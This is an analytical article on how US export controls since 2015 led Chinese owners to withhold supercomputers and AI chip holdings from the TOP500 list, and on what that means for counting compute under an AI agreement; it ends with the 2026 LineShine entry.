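# How US export controls reduced disclosure of Chinese supercomputers and AI chip holdings

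## The TOP500 list, US export controls and the verification of AI compute

US export controls on computing hardware require a government licence to ship certain processors to China, or to ship controlled goods of any kind to certain Chinese buyers. The United States has applied them to Chinese supercomputing centres since 2015 and to AI chips (processors built for the parallel arithmetic used to train and run AI, such as Nvidia's H100 or Huawei's Ascend) since 2022. Over the same period, China's newest supercomputers stopped appearing on the TOP500, the public ranking of the world's fastest machines, and companies with restricted chips have had reason to say little about them. This lack of information matters for any international agreement on AI development, because the parties would need to know how much computing hardware each side already has.

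### What the TOP500 records

The TOP500 project began in 1993 to track trends in high-performance computing, and it publishes its ranking every June and November. In its call for submissions, TOP500 (2026) names the company Prometeus GmbH as the operator and asks supercomputer owners to report performance results to Jack Dongarra, a computer scientist at the University of Tennessee. Prometeus alone decides which machines to list and may remove one without giving a reason.

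Applicants to the TOP500 list state the machine's maker and model, site and country, year of installation, field of use, memory, and number and type of processors. Outsiders may be able to work out a machine's chip count from its published entry, whether or not the form asks for one. For example, Microsoft's Eagle, seventh on the June list (TOP500, 2026), is listed with 2,073,600 cores, 48-core Intel processors and Nvidia H100 chips. Microsoft's servers of this type hold two of the Intel processors and eight H100s. If each of the 132 processing blocks on an H100 counts as one core, a server has 1,152 cores, and the total comes to exactly 1,800 servers, or 14,400 H100s.

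The TOP500 ranks machines by a single number, their speed on Linpack (HPL), a program that times the solution of a very large system of linear equations. The rules require the program to split the matrix of coefficients into a lower and an upper triangular matrix (LU factorisation), swapping rows to keep rounding errors small, and then to find the unknowns by substitution. For n equations this takes about (2/3)n³ arithmetic operations, and the score is the number of operations divided by the time. With 20 million equations the count is about 5.3 × 10²¹, so a machine that finishes in 40 minutes runs at about 2.2 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, or 2.2 exaflop/s, which is roughly the speed of the machine that led the June 2026 list.

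TOP500 requires all Linpack arithmetic to be in 64-bit precision. It excludes programs that compute at lower precision and then refine the answer, or that imitate 64-bit arithmetic with integers. Engineers who simulate weather or nuclear explosions often need that precision, but developers train and run AI models mostly in 16-bit or 8-bit arithmetic, which AI chips perform many times faster. A machine's Linpack rank is therefore a weak guide to its value for AI, and the owner of a large AI cluster can put it to full commercial use without running Linpack.

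TOP500 staff check submissions by comparing sources. They also draw a random sample of the 500 systems and ask whoever supplied the information to put them in touch with the site. They exclude machines assembled only to win a place on the list, and they limit how much of a vendor's total may come from systems at the vendor's own premises. Because the sample comes from machines already in the database, it can expose false entries but not missing ones. TOP500 is a private project with no authority over owners. They submit because a high rank brings prestige and helps vendors sell, and those who no longer want the attention can choose not to.

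### US controls from 2015 to 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls. The earliest measures against Chinese supercomputing used its Entity List, which names organisations that suppliers need a licence to send controlled goods to. A committee of officials from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, and in some cases the Treasury, decides who goes on the list. The committee can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

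In February 2015 the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), which designs the Tianhe supercomputers, to its Entity List, together with the national supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin. *Addition of Certain Persons to the Entity List* (2015) states that NUDT had used US-made processors and boards to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and that both machines were "believed to be used in nuclear explosive activities". Tianhe-2, in Guangzhou, was then first on the TOP500, with 32,000 Intel Xeon processors and 48,000 Intel coprocessors. BIS did not ban sales outright but said it would review licence applications case by case. Intel applied for a licence to supply chips for an upgrade that would have doubled the Guangzhou centre's capacity, and by April 2015 the US government had refused. NUDT later replaced the Intel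 coprocessors with a Chinese design. In 2016 China introduced Sunway TaihuLight, which used Chinese processors and took first place on the TOP500.

No supplier, American or foreign, may send a listed organisation any item covered by the US Export Administration Regulations without a licence from BIS, according to a 2019 client summary by the law firm Baker McKenzie. The regulations cover goods in the United States, US-made goods anywhere, and some foreign-made goods that contain US parts or depend on US technology. The licence requirement applies whether the listed organisation is the buyer, an intermediary or the final user. A distributor who sells servers to an unlisted trading company therefore still needs a licence if a listed centre will run them. Listings do not automatically cover subsidiaries. BIS extended them to companies at least half-owned by a listed one in September 2025, but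 suspended the extension that November, now until January 2027.

Being on the US Entity List does not bar an organisation from publishing. The national supercomputing centre in Shenzhen has been on the list since 2021, and its machine led the TOP500 in June 2026. If Entity List designations reduce disclosure, they do so by changing what an owner could lose by disclosing.

In June 2019, BIS made a second round of supercomputer listings, adding the computer maker Sugon, three affiliated chip companies (Higon and two firms in Chengdu) and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which belongs to a research institute of the Chinese military. In *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019), BIS identified Sugon, the Wuxi institute and NUDT as the leaders of China's effort to build exascale computers, machines that perform at least 10¹⁸ operations per second. This time it set a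 presumption of denial, under which officials refuse a licence unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise. BIS used Sugon's own disclosures as part of its case against the company, noting that it had "publicly acknowledged a variety of military end uses and end users".

BIS also reported that NUDT, since its listing in 2015, had bought goods under the name Hunan Guofang Keji University and at four addresses not yet on the Entity List. When BIS published the 2015 listings without notice, it argued that a warning would give the targets an incentive to hurry their purchases, adopt new aliases and change addresses. US officials therefore saw concealment from customs and suppliers as a predictable response to the controls, but this does not prove that a listed centre would also withdraw from a public ranking.

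In April 2021 BIS added seven more organisations to the Entity List: the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and the chip designers Tianjin Phytium, Sunway Microelectronics and the Shanghai High-Performance Integrated Circuit Design Center (Federal Register, 2021). The US Department of Commerce cited their support for China's military modernisation (*Commerce Adds Seven Chinese Supercomputing Entities to Entity List*, 2021). Three other centres had been added in 2015, so the list now included seven national supercomputing centres and several of the firms that supplied them with Chinese processors.

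In October 2022, BIS began requiring a licence for advanced AI chips going to any buyer in China. It also restricted goods meant for use in Chinese supercomputers, even where the Entity List did not name the operator. Companies with no military customers and no listing now had to consider what they would reveal by disclosing their hardware. The Reuters article *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that BIS tightened the rules in October 2023 because Nvidia had designed chips that fell just below the 2022 performance limits. The new rules covered more chips, added countries in the Middle East and applied to the overseas operations of companies headquartered in China.

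Nvidia then designed the H20, a slower chip that met the new limits and sold well in China. In April 2025 the Commerce Department required a licence for that chip too. It lifted the restriction in July, but the Chinese government then restricted imports of the H20, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

The H200, a much stronger chip, has had a similar history. President Trump said in December 2025 that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 BIS replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review. According to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026), shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half the quantity sold to US customers for domestic use, an independent US laboratory must test the chips, buyers must follow compliance procedures, and chips that pass through the United States incur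 a 25 per cent tariff. *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (Khaleej Times, 2026) reports that by May the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 chips each. It also cites people familiar with the matter who said that no chips had arrived.

Nvidia later sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family in the quarter that ended on 25 October. On 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them but gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. At the end of November 2026, US exporters may still apply for a licence to sell the H200 to China, but Nvidia is shipping none and Beijing limits imports.

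Even this legal trade leaves the number of chips in China uncertain, because US approvals are a poor guide to what Chinese companies hold. In November, a congressional committee released figures, reported by Reuters, showing that the administration approved nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026. Yet about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, and several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

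In the same month, BIS closed another route to restricted chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in foreign data centres. *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026) describes a new rule that requires exporters to get a licence to supply any data centre in the world that gives companies headquartered in China, or in certain other restricted countries, access to more than a set amount of computing power. The threshold equals about 750 H100s, according to a calculation cited in *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for US companies that meet reporting requirements.

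### Why an agreement would count chips

Chips are the part of AI development that inspectors could most plausibly find. Developers train the most capable models on many thousands of AI chips at once. Few companies can make these chips, and a large installation needs a building, cooling and a heavy power supply, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm or a trained model as a file. A limit on training, or a duty to report large training runs, would therefore depend on knowing how many chips each party has and where they are. Each party to an agreement would first declare its chips and their locations. Inspectors would check these declarations to establish a baseline inventory, the first complete count of existing chips. They could then calculate later holdings by adding the chips each party had acquired since the baseline and subtracting those it had sold or scrapped. If a party left 100,000 chips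 out of the baseline and kept them, every later total would be 100,000 too low, however well the inspectors tracked new purchases.

Since chips differ widely in computing power, analysts usually convert them to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing, calculates it by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by those of one Nvidia H100. The figures are for "dense" arithmetic, which leaves out the higher speeds that some chips reach by skipping zeros. Nvidia's older A100 performs 624 trillion such operations per second and the H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so one A100 is 0.315 H100e. One smuggling case in Epoch's database involved 400 A100s, or 126 H100e.

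The H100-equivalent (H100e) understates the capacity of chips built to answer users' requests after a model has been trained. To generate text, a chip must reread the model's parameters from memory for each new word or part of a word, so memory speed often limits it more than arithmetic speed does. Nvidia cut the H20's arithmetic speed to satisfy the 2023 rules but gave it fast memory, and the H100e formula counts only arithmetic speed. Epoch estimates that China imported almost $18 billion of H20s before the April 2025 restriction, equal to about 220,000 H100e, or roughly $80,000 per H100e. In two of the smuggling cases in the same study, H100s were worth about $25,000 each. Some of that difference must reflect scarcity, since Chinese buyers could not legally import the H100, but they were evidently also paying for something the unit doesn't measure. An inventory in H100e alone would make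 a country with many H20s look weaker at running AI models than it is.

This section examines the claim that US export controls cause owners of supercomputers and AI chips to stop disclosing them. An owner that reveals a machine or a stock of chips may lose its suppliers, give BIS grounds for a listing or expose how the chips reached it. If owners stay silent for these reasons, governments that later negotiate an agreement on AI compute will start without a reliable count of what exists, and with little public evidence for checking one another's declarations.

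## Why new Chinese supercomputers disappeared from the TOP500

### What an entry reveals

An owner who submits a machine to the TOP500 discloses its location and hardware as well as its speed. In 2020 the list included a small computer that Sugon had built for the Computer Network Information Center of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in Beijing. TOP500 published the site, the maker, the processor model (Intel's Xeon Gold 6248), the number of cores (24,000), the network linking the servers (InfiniBand), the power draw (230 kilowatts), the operating system and the Intel software used for the benchmark run. Each entry also gives two speeds. Rmax is the best result on the Linpack benchmark, and Rpeak is the theoretical peak, which the hardware would reach if every arithmetic unit worked all the time. The Beijing machine had an Rmax of 1.34 petaflop/s (1.34 × 10¹⁵ operations per second) and an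 Rpeak of 1.92 petaflop/s.

Outsiders can use these figures to work out the number of processors (here 1,200, with 20 cores each) and some details of the hardware. Dividing the peak speed by the number of cores and by the clock speed (2.5 billion cycles per second) gives 32 operations per core per cycle. This figure is already public for an Intel chip, but the same calculation would reveal part of the design of an unannounced Chinese processor. The entry also gives the size of the problem solved, 3.73 million equations. A matrix of that size fills about 111 terabytes at eight bytes per number, so the machine has at least that much memory.

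Meuer, Strohmaier and colleagues (2026) publish the list as a data file, which makes it easy to search for every machine with a given processor or maker. A regulator could use the main fields as follows:

| Published field | What a regulator can infer |
|---|---|
| Site | Which organisation to put on the Entity List |
| Manufacturer | Which company buys the parts and assembles the machines |
| Processor | Which supplier to cut off or, for a Chinese design, which designer and perhaps which foundry (a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs) |
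| Core count | How many processors the owner obtained, for comparison with suppliers' sales |
| Interconnect | Who supplied the network, and whether the machine suits large simulations or ordinary cloud work |
| Rmax | How well the machine works in practice |
| Rpeak | Whether the machine falls under the 2022 supercomputer rule |
| Power | With Rmax, the energy efficiency, which is a clue to how advanced the foundry is |

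TOP500 (2015) named the exact models of both Intel chips in Tianhe-2, the Xeon E5-2692 processor and the Xeon Phi 31S1P coprocessor. The machine had been on the list since 2013, so before US officials restricted sales to the Guangzhou centre in 2015, they could have used the list to identify the parts it depended on, whether or not they did.

Peak speed gained legal importance in October 2022, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) defined a supercomputer as a system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, within a volume of 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). A supplier needs a licence if it knows its controlled goods are for such a machine in China, and it would struggle to claim it didn't know once the owner has published a peak above the threshold.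 Sunway TaihuLight, at 125.4 petaflop/s, is above the threshold, while Tianhe-2, at 54.9 petaflop/s in 2015, would have been below it.

Owners can withhold some details and still appear on the list. TOP500 (2024) attributes two Lenovo machines in China to "Service Provider T" and gives no power figure for either. TOP500's page for another owner, *Government Agency (S)*, gives only the city, Beijing, but identifies the machine as a Sugon with Intel processors. Microsoft's Eagle has no power figure either, so a missing one is not a sign of Chinese secrecy. An alias protects an owner that fears being named, but it doesn't hide the processor, and it would do little to disguise a flagship machine that only a few centres could house.

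### The owner's choice

An owner has to weigh the prestige of a high rank against the risk that publishing will bring new controls. Let B be the benefit of publishing, Δp the amount by which publishing raises the probability of new controls, and L the loss that those controls would cause. The owner gains by publishing if

B > Δp × L

Suppose, using invented numbers, that first place is worth $10 million and that publishing raises the probability of new controls from 20 to 25 per cent. An owner that depends on a foreign foundry for its next machine might lose $500 million if the controls came. The expected cost of publishing is then 0.05 × $500 million, or $25 million, which is more than first place is worth, so the owner stays silent. An owner that can buy every part in China might lose only $50 million, so it publishes because the expected cost is just $2.5 million.

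Jack Dongarra, who collects the Linpack results for the TOP500, told the US broadcaster Voice of America that programs written for China's earlier machines, which used Western technology, also had to be rewritten for the new ones. VOA's *Who is the strongest computer in the world?* quotes him as calling this a potentially huge challenge.

A TOP500 entry adds to the owner's expected cost only to the extent that it makes US restrictions more likely, so it adds little if US officials already know about the machine from scientific papers or are going to restrict the owner anyway. The decision to publish also depends on who makes it. Suppose a ministry decides for the self-sufficient owner above, and publishing would also raise the risk of restrictions by one percentage point for each of four other centres, each of which would lose $500 million if restricted. That adds $20 million to the expected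 cost, and the ministry keeps the machine off the list even though its owner would have gained by publishing.

### From the 2015 listings to Sugon's withheld machine

The first Chinese centres on the Entity List kept publishing results. In 2018, three years after its listing, the Guangzhou centre published a Linpack result of 61.4 petaflop/s for Tianhe-2A, a version of Tianhe-2 rebuilt with Chinese coprocessors, up from 33.9 for the original. Sunway TaihuLight, which uses Chinese processors, had appeared on the TOP500 in 2016. In both cases the owner had already replaced the US parts most exposed to export controls, so it had less to lose from further controls.

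In the first known case of withholding a flagship, Chinese decision-makers kept Sugon's newest Shuguang supercomputers out of the June 2019 TOP500 to avoid inflaming the trade dispute with the United States, according to unnamed sources in the South China Morning Post's *China ‘has decided not to fan the flames on supercomputing rivalry’*. The sources said the machines could exceed 200 petaflop/s and were more than 50 per cent faster than the best US computers. The machines were at the Chinese Academy of Sciences centre whose small Sugon computer was on the list a year later.

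The claimed speed is uncertain. Summit, the leading US machine, had scored 148.6 petaflop/s on Linpack, so a machine 50 per cent faster would have scored about 223. The same newspaper had reported in March that China was aiming for a 50 per cent lead, according to The Star's *US retains its position as country with the fastest supercomputers* (2019), so the June claim may have repeated that target rather than reported a measurement. If 200 petaflop/s was a theoretical peak, the machine would only have matched Summit, whose peak was also about 200.

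BIS added Sugon and four other organisations to the Entity List within days of the TOP500's publication. The decision to withhold came before the listing, so the listing can't have caused it. The motive could have been fear of a listing or a wish for calm before Presidents Trump and Xi met at the G20 summit that month, and the sources' account fits either motive. Sugon's silence did not prevent the listing or the loss of its US chip suppliers. David Bader, a computer scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told VOA that Sugon switched from Intel processors and Nvidia accelerators to chips from Hygon (spelled "Higon" in the BIS notice), whose processor cores still derived from US technology.

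### The 2021 listings and the reported halt

The April 2021 listings covered chip designers as well as supercomputing centres. Processors designed in China may still be made by a foreign foundry, so the listings could cut off supply even to a centre that had switched from Intel to Chinese processors. In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security widened the licence requirements for 28 Chinese organisations to cover more foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. Sixteen of the 28 were the supercomputing organisations it had listed in 2015, 2019 and 2021.

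Thirteen months after the 2021 listings, a Chinese scientist said that submissions to the TOP500 had "halted indefinitely" and blamed "trade frictions" with the United States, according to the South China Morning Post's *China's supercomputer Sunway TaihuLight falls to sixth place*. He spoke anonymously because he had no permission to talk to the press. "Indefinitely" suggests a policy rather than separate decisions by owners, but the claim rests on one unnamed person, and China's science ministry did not respond to the newspaper's request for comment. *No sign of China's new supercomputers among world's Top500*, by Chik in the same newspaper, attributes the same explanation to a Chinese scientist involved in the project, who may well be the same man.

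Dongarra is the most widely quoted source, and he knows directly what owners submit. He told Chik that "nothing has been officially submitted" for the new machines, which he knew about from research papers. He is less able to explain why. In September 2022 he told VOA that the processors might come from TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry, and that the United States might act against TSMC if China published the machines' performance. He called the part about TSMC a guess.

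Dongarra later attended a workshop in Beijing on software for exascale computers. He told Ling in *US guru says China's supercomputer power may exceed all countries* that the Chinese scientists seemed "quite proud of the machines they have" and that three exascale machines might already be running. He speculated that China may have kept them off the TOP500 because taking first place could lead the United States to restrict technology further.

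Later reporting stated that inference more firmly. In 2024 Asia Financial, summarising an interview in The Wall Street Journal, reported Dongarra as saying without qualification that China held back results because Beijing feared tougher US action. The two interviews also differ on whether China had any results to withhold. Dongarra told Ling that the machines had "not run the benchmarks", but told the Journal that their owners "just haven't submitted the results". If what he told Ling was correct, there were no Linpack scores to hide at that point.

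### When the submissions stopped

Published accounts give different dates for the end of Chinese submissions. Jon Peddie Research's *China’s LineShine tops the TOP500* dates the last Chinese Linpack result to 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the TOP500 with a CPU-only supercomputer* says that China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021. *China's influence wanes in global supercomputing rankings amid US restrictions* (Hsiao, 2024) reports that the June 2023 list had no new Chinese machines. Separating flagships from ordinary systems resolves much of the disagreement.

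TaihuLight, in 2016, was the last new Chinese flagship on the list before LineShine, the Shenzhen machine that took first place in June 2026. The 2018 Tianhe-2A result came from an upgrade to an existing machine. The 2019 date fits the withheld Shuguang machines, and the 2021 date fits the period when China's exascale computers were coming into use, but submissions did not stop entirely at either date. China's total rose from 219 systems in June 2019 to 227 that November, according to a TOP500 release reprinted by CDRinfo, so at least eight new Chinese systems joined after the US added Sugon to its Entity List. The true number was probably higher, because the speed needed to enter the TOP500 rose from 1.02 to 1.14 petaflop/s (TOP500, 2019), which pushes older machines off the list.

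The table gives the number of systems in each country. The figures for 2023 and 2024 come from Hsiao, those for 2025 from TOP500 and those for 2026 from the Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026).

| Edition | Systems in China | Systems in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| June 2016 | 167 | 165 |
| June 2018 | 206 | 124 |
| November 2019 | 227 | 118 |
| June 2023 | 134 | 150 |
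| November 2024 | 62 | 172 |
| June 2025 | 46 | 173 |
| June 2026 | 30 | 162 |

TOP500 gives 63 rather than 62 for November 2024. It also reports that China introduced no new machines in that edition or the next.

A system stays on the TOP500 until faster machines push it out, so the total for a country that submits nothing new will fall towards zero, even if it keeps its old machines running and builds many more. According to TOP500's *Highlights* (2024), the machine in last place in November 2024 had been 455th six months earlier, so new and upgraded systems had displaced 45 others. The fall from 227 to 46 therefore reflects the decline in Chinese submissions and is almost no evidence of China's computing capacity.

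The pace of the decline suggests that some small Chinese systems were still joining the list after 2019. China's total shrank by about 7 per cent per edition between November 2019 and June 2023, then by about 22 per cent per edition over the next three editions. If all Chinese submissions had ended in 2019, the total would probably have fallen faster in the early years. This evidence is not conclusive, because many of the machines were new in 2019 and would have taken a few years to fall to the bottom of the list.

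Another explanation Hsiao offers for the later decline is that the Commerce Department added Inspur, a large Chinese server maker, to the Entity List in March 2023. Inspur-built systems on the TOP500 fell by 32, from 43 in June 2023 to 11 in November 2024, while China's total fell by 72. Entity listing can't remove a computer that is already ranked, but it can stop the maker from building replacements, which could account for part of the shortage of new systems. It doesn't explain why Lenovo, which was not on the Entity List, had no new systems in China either.

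Chinese organisations were also still installing supercomputers. *China Publishes Its Own Top 100 Supercomputer List* (Tom's Hardware, 2023) describes a ranking that several figures in Chinese supercomputing presented that year, in which 21 of the 50 fastest systems had gone into service between 2021 and 2023. China was already adding no systems to the TOP500 in 2024, when owners elsewhere were still adding dozens every six months. Submissions from other countries have fallen only recently, and the November 2026 list had just 27 new systems, the fewest ever (TOP500, 2026).

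The evidence about why systems disappeared is stronger for flagships than for ordinary systems. For flagships, it consists of two sets of anonymous sources, Dongarra's inference, and the timing of the 2019 and 2021 additions to the US Entity List. For the small commercial clusters that made up most of the 227, there is little evidence beyond timing, which fits two US measures equally well. The June 2023 edition came eight months after the United States restricted AI chips and three months after it added Inspur to the Entity List. The owner of a new Chinese cluster with restricted Nvidia chips would have had to name them in a TOP500 entry, which was a reason not to submit one. But an owner who couldn't buy enough chips would also have been absent.

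### OceanLight and Tianhe-3

China has not kept its exascale programme secret. In 2019 the South China Morning Post reported that centres in Qingdao, Tianjin and Shenzhen expected to complete exascale machines in 2020, 2021 and 2022. By 2022 China had completed three exascale prototypes: a new Sunway system (known abroad as OceanLight), NUDT's Tianhe-3 and a machine from Sugon. The newspaper noted that their developers were disclosing less than a TOP500 entry requires.

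Most of what outsiders know about OceanLight comes from scientific papers, some written for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for large scientific computations. A Chinese team won the prize in 2021 for simulating a quantum circuit on OceanLight. The team reported 1.2 exaflop/s, but in 32-bit arithmetic, so the figure can't be compared with a Linpack score. According to Asia Financial, which cited a 2023 paper, the machine has 39 million cores, more than four times as many as Frontier, the leading US machine at the time. Each processor has 390 cores, which implies about 100,000 processors.

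OceanLight's speed is hard to judge without a Linpack result. VOA relayed a report of a peak speed of 1.3 exaflop/s and described it as higher than Frontier's, but this compared OceanLight's theoretical peak with Frontier's measured score of 1.1 exaflop/s. Frontier's theoretical peak was about 1.7 exaflop/s. TaihuLight reached 74 per cent of its peak on Linpack. At the same ratio, OceanLight would score about 0.96 exaflop/s, just short of exascale, and at 80 per cent it would score 1.04. OceanLight's owner has never published the efficiency figure needed to determine whether China had an exascale computer in 2022 by the TOP500's measure.

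Even less is known about Tianhe-3. In December 2023 the Guangzhou centre unveiled Tianhe Xingyi, which reportedly outperformed Tianhe-2 in computing power, networking and storage. Many writers treat Tianhe Xingyi and Tianhe-3 as the same machine. Notebookcheck (2024) reports a rumour linking Tianhe-3 to a processor design called Matrix-3000.

Different incentives may explain why scientists publish papers about machines that their centres keep off the TOP500. The scientists gain from publishing, while new controls would mostly hurt the centres and their suppliers. A paper also reveals less than a TOP500 entry. Scientists have to describe the hardware well enough for reviewers to judge the computation, but they don't need to include a Linpack score or disclose where the processors were made. Ling quotes Dongarra as saying that such papers gave researchers only "a general idea" of the machines'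 designs and capabilities.

### China's own Top 100 list

China's own ranking left out just as much. The 2023 edition included no exascale machine, and 72 of its 100 systems had anonymous owners. Tom's Hardware published these details of the five fastest:

| Owner | Processor | Cores | Rmax (petaflop/s) | Rpeak (petaflop/s) | Year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Server Provider" | "Heterogeneous many-core processor" | 15,974,400 | 487.9 | 620 | 2023 |
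| "Server Provider" | CPU and GPU, models not given | 460,000 | 208.3 | 390 | 2022 |
| "Server Provider" | CPU and GPU, models not given | 285,000 | 125.0 | 240 | 2021 |
| National Parallel Computer Engineering Technology Research Center | 40,960 Sunway SW26010 (TaihuLight) | 10,649,600 | 93.0 | 125.4 | 2016 |
| "Server Provider" | CPU and GPU, models not given | 190,000 | 87.0 | 160 | 2021 |

All five supercomputers have peak performance above the 100 petaflop/s threshold in the US supercomputer rule. The four newest have no named owner or processor model. TaihuLight has both, but its TOP500 listing had already made them public.

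The 2024 edition of China's domestic list contained no new systems, according to Data Center Dynamics' *China publishes list of its most powerful supercomputers* (2024), and its leader would have placed fifth on the TOP500. Tom's Hardware's *China releases Top 100 supercomputer list for 2024* (2024) reported only a change in combined performance, which it attributed to minor upgrades. Average performance had risen by 55 per cent the year before, so someone in China probably did install a machine fast enough to qualify. US officials also read domestic rankings, so an owner that avoids the TOP500 for fear of new controls has the same reason to stay off this list.

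The fastest of the four anonymous machines is probably a smaller relative of OceanLight, or a section of it, running on Chinese-designed chips. It has exactly one and a half times as many cores as TaihuLight, which is what 40,960 processors (the number in TaihuLight) with 390 cores each (the number in OceanLight's processor) would give. Tom's Hardware speculated instead that the four machines used AMD, Intel or Nvidia chips bought through unofficial channels, and thought this likely for the fastest.

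The speculation about foreign chips is more plausible for the three machines that combine CPUs and GPUs. Their peak speeds are between 842 and 848 billion operations per second per core. These figures are close enough to suggest that all three machines use the same hardware, but they don't identify the supplier.

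## LineShine's return in 2026 and what it says about the cause

### What the Shenzhen centre disclosed

On 23 June 2026, a Chinese supercomputer called LineShine entered the TOP500 in first place. It was the first new Chinese flagship in the ranking for ten years. It is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, which has been on the Entity List since April 2021. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its Linpack speed as 2.198 exaflop/s, about 80 per cent of its theoretical peak. The previous leader, El Capitan at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, had reached 1.809 exaflop/s.

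LineShine has 13,789,440 cores and draws 42.2 megawatts. The other four exascale machines on the list get most of their speed from graphics processors (GPUs), a category that includes Nvidia's H100. LineShine runs entirely on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose processors found in any computer. Its CPU is a Chinese design called the LX2.

The centre was open about LineShine before the ranking came out. It unveiled the machine on 27 April, according to *China's LineShine beats US El Capitan in Top500 supercomputer rankings* (Xin, 2026). Jack Dongarra inspected it in person, according to The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips*. On the day of the ranking, he published *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (Dongarra, 2026), which describes the memory, the network, the cabinet layout and the peak speed at four levels of precision in 14 pages. He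 also reports that scientists had submitted 14 papers based on work with LineShine for the Gordon Bell Prize and its climate counterpart.

The published figures agree with one another. Dongarra gives the size of the Linpack problem as 37,647,359 equations, and Glenn Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on large supercomputers, gives the running time as 16,181 seconds, or about four and a half hours. A problem of that size takes about 3.56 × 10²² operations, and dividing by the time gives 2.198 exaflop/s. The matrix would take up 11.3 of the machine's 13 petabytes of memory. An owner could invent numbers that pass these checks, but Dongarra also saw the machine, which would be harder to fake.

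Sources disagree on the number of nodes (servers, each with two LX2 processors). A node has 608 cores, so the TOP500 entry implies 22,680 nodes, the same number as in Dongarra's report. Tom's Hardware gives 20,480, which may come from a scientific run, since Dongarra describes a drug-screening job that used exactly that many. Lockwood infers 23,552 from a network diagram that LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong, showed at the June conference. The TOP500 figure probably covers only the nodes that took part in the benchmark. If the diagram shows the whole machine, the entry omits 872 nodes, or 1,744 processors, without being false.

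### What it withheld

Dongarra's report says that the exact processor model, fabrication process and manufacturer are "not stated". Jon Peddie Research has attributed the LX2 to Huawei, and the project's pilot phase reportedly ran on Huawei servers. Tom's Hardware considers the Chinese foundry SMIC the obvious candidate for manufacturer, because China cannot use TSMC or buy the most advanced chipmaking tools. It found no confirmation of this.

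LineShine's power efficiency is only weak evidence of the manufacturing process used for its chips. The machine performs 52 billion operations per second per watt on Linpack, compared with El Capitan's 61 billion, which suggests fairly advanced chips. But running chips slowly also saves power, and the LX2 runs at only 1.55 GHz. The centre therefore disclosed almost everything about the machine's performance but withheld what US officials would need to identify the factory that made its chips.

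### No second machine in November

LineShine kept first place in November 2026, and TOP500 noted that "No other big system from China was reported". China's total fell to 18 systems, against 163 for the United States, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026), which relays figures from China's state news agency, Xinhua. China had 30 systems in June. Only 27 new systems joined the November list, so 27 dropped off, at least 12 of them Chinese.

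LineShine also led China's domestic Top 100 that month. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) reports that it was 4.5 times as fast as the 2025 leader. That puts the 2025 leader at about 488 petaflop/s, the same speed as the anonymous machine that led the domestic list in 2023. The owners of OceanLight and Tianhe-3 had apparently kept full-scale results off the domestic list as well.

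### Fear of new controls

Chinese owners have submitted some flagships and withheld others, and a good explanation has to account for both.

| Machine | Owner or builder already on the Entity List? | Processors | Fast enough for first place? | On the TOP500? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunway TaihuLight, 2016 | No | Chinese design | Yes | Yes |
| Tianhe-2A, 2018 | Yes | Intel, with Chinese coprocessors | No | Yes |
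| Sugon's Shuguang, 2019 | No, but within days | Not known | Reportedly | No |
| OceanLight, 2021 | Yes | Chinese design | Probably | No |
| Tianhe-3, about 2022 | Yes | Reportedly Chinese design | Not known | No |
| LineShine, 2026 | Yes | Chinese design | Yes | Yes |

If owners stay silent because they fear new controls, machines like LineShine should reappear first. BIS had already listed the Shenzhen centre, and the machine contains no US processors that BIS could cut off. US officials also already knew about the machine from its unveiling and the scientific papers, so a TOP500 entry added little risk.

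However, most of this is also true of OceanLight. BIS listed the Wuxi centre, home of the earlier Sunway flagship, and companies that design Sunway processors on the same day as the Shenzhen centre. NUDT has been on the list since 2015. Neither Wuxi nor NUDT has put a new flagship on the TOP500 since those listings, apart from the Tianhe-2A upgrade. If fear of sanctions depended only on who is listed and who designed the chips, it could not explain why Shenzhen published and they didn't.

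The difference may lie in where the chips were made. Dongarra guessed in 2022 that TSMC might have produced the processors for the earlier exascale machines. If so, the owners could have lost access to their foundry by publishing the details. The Shenzhen centre started developing LineShine's hardware in 2023, after the October 2022 rules had restricted supplies to Chinese supercomputers, so its designers had good reason to choose a factory in China. Shenzhen would then have had less to lose from publishing than Wuxi. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders can't test it while the owners of all three machines conceal who made the chips.

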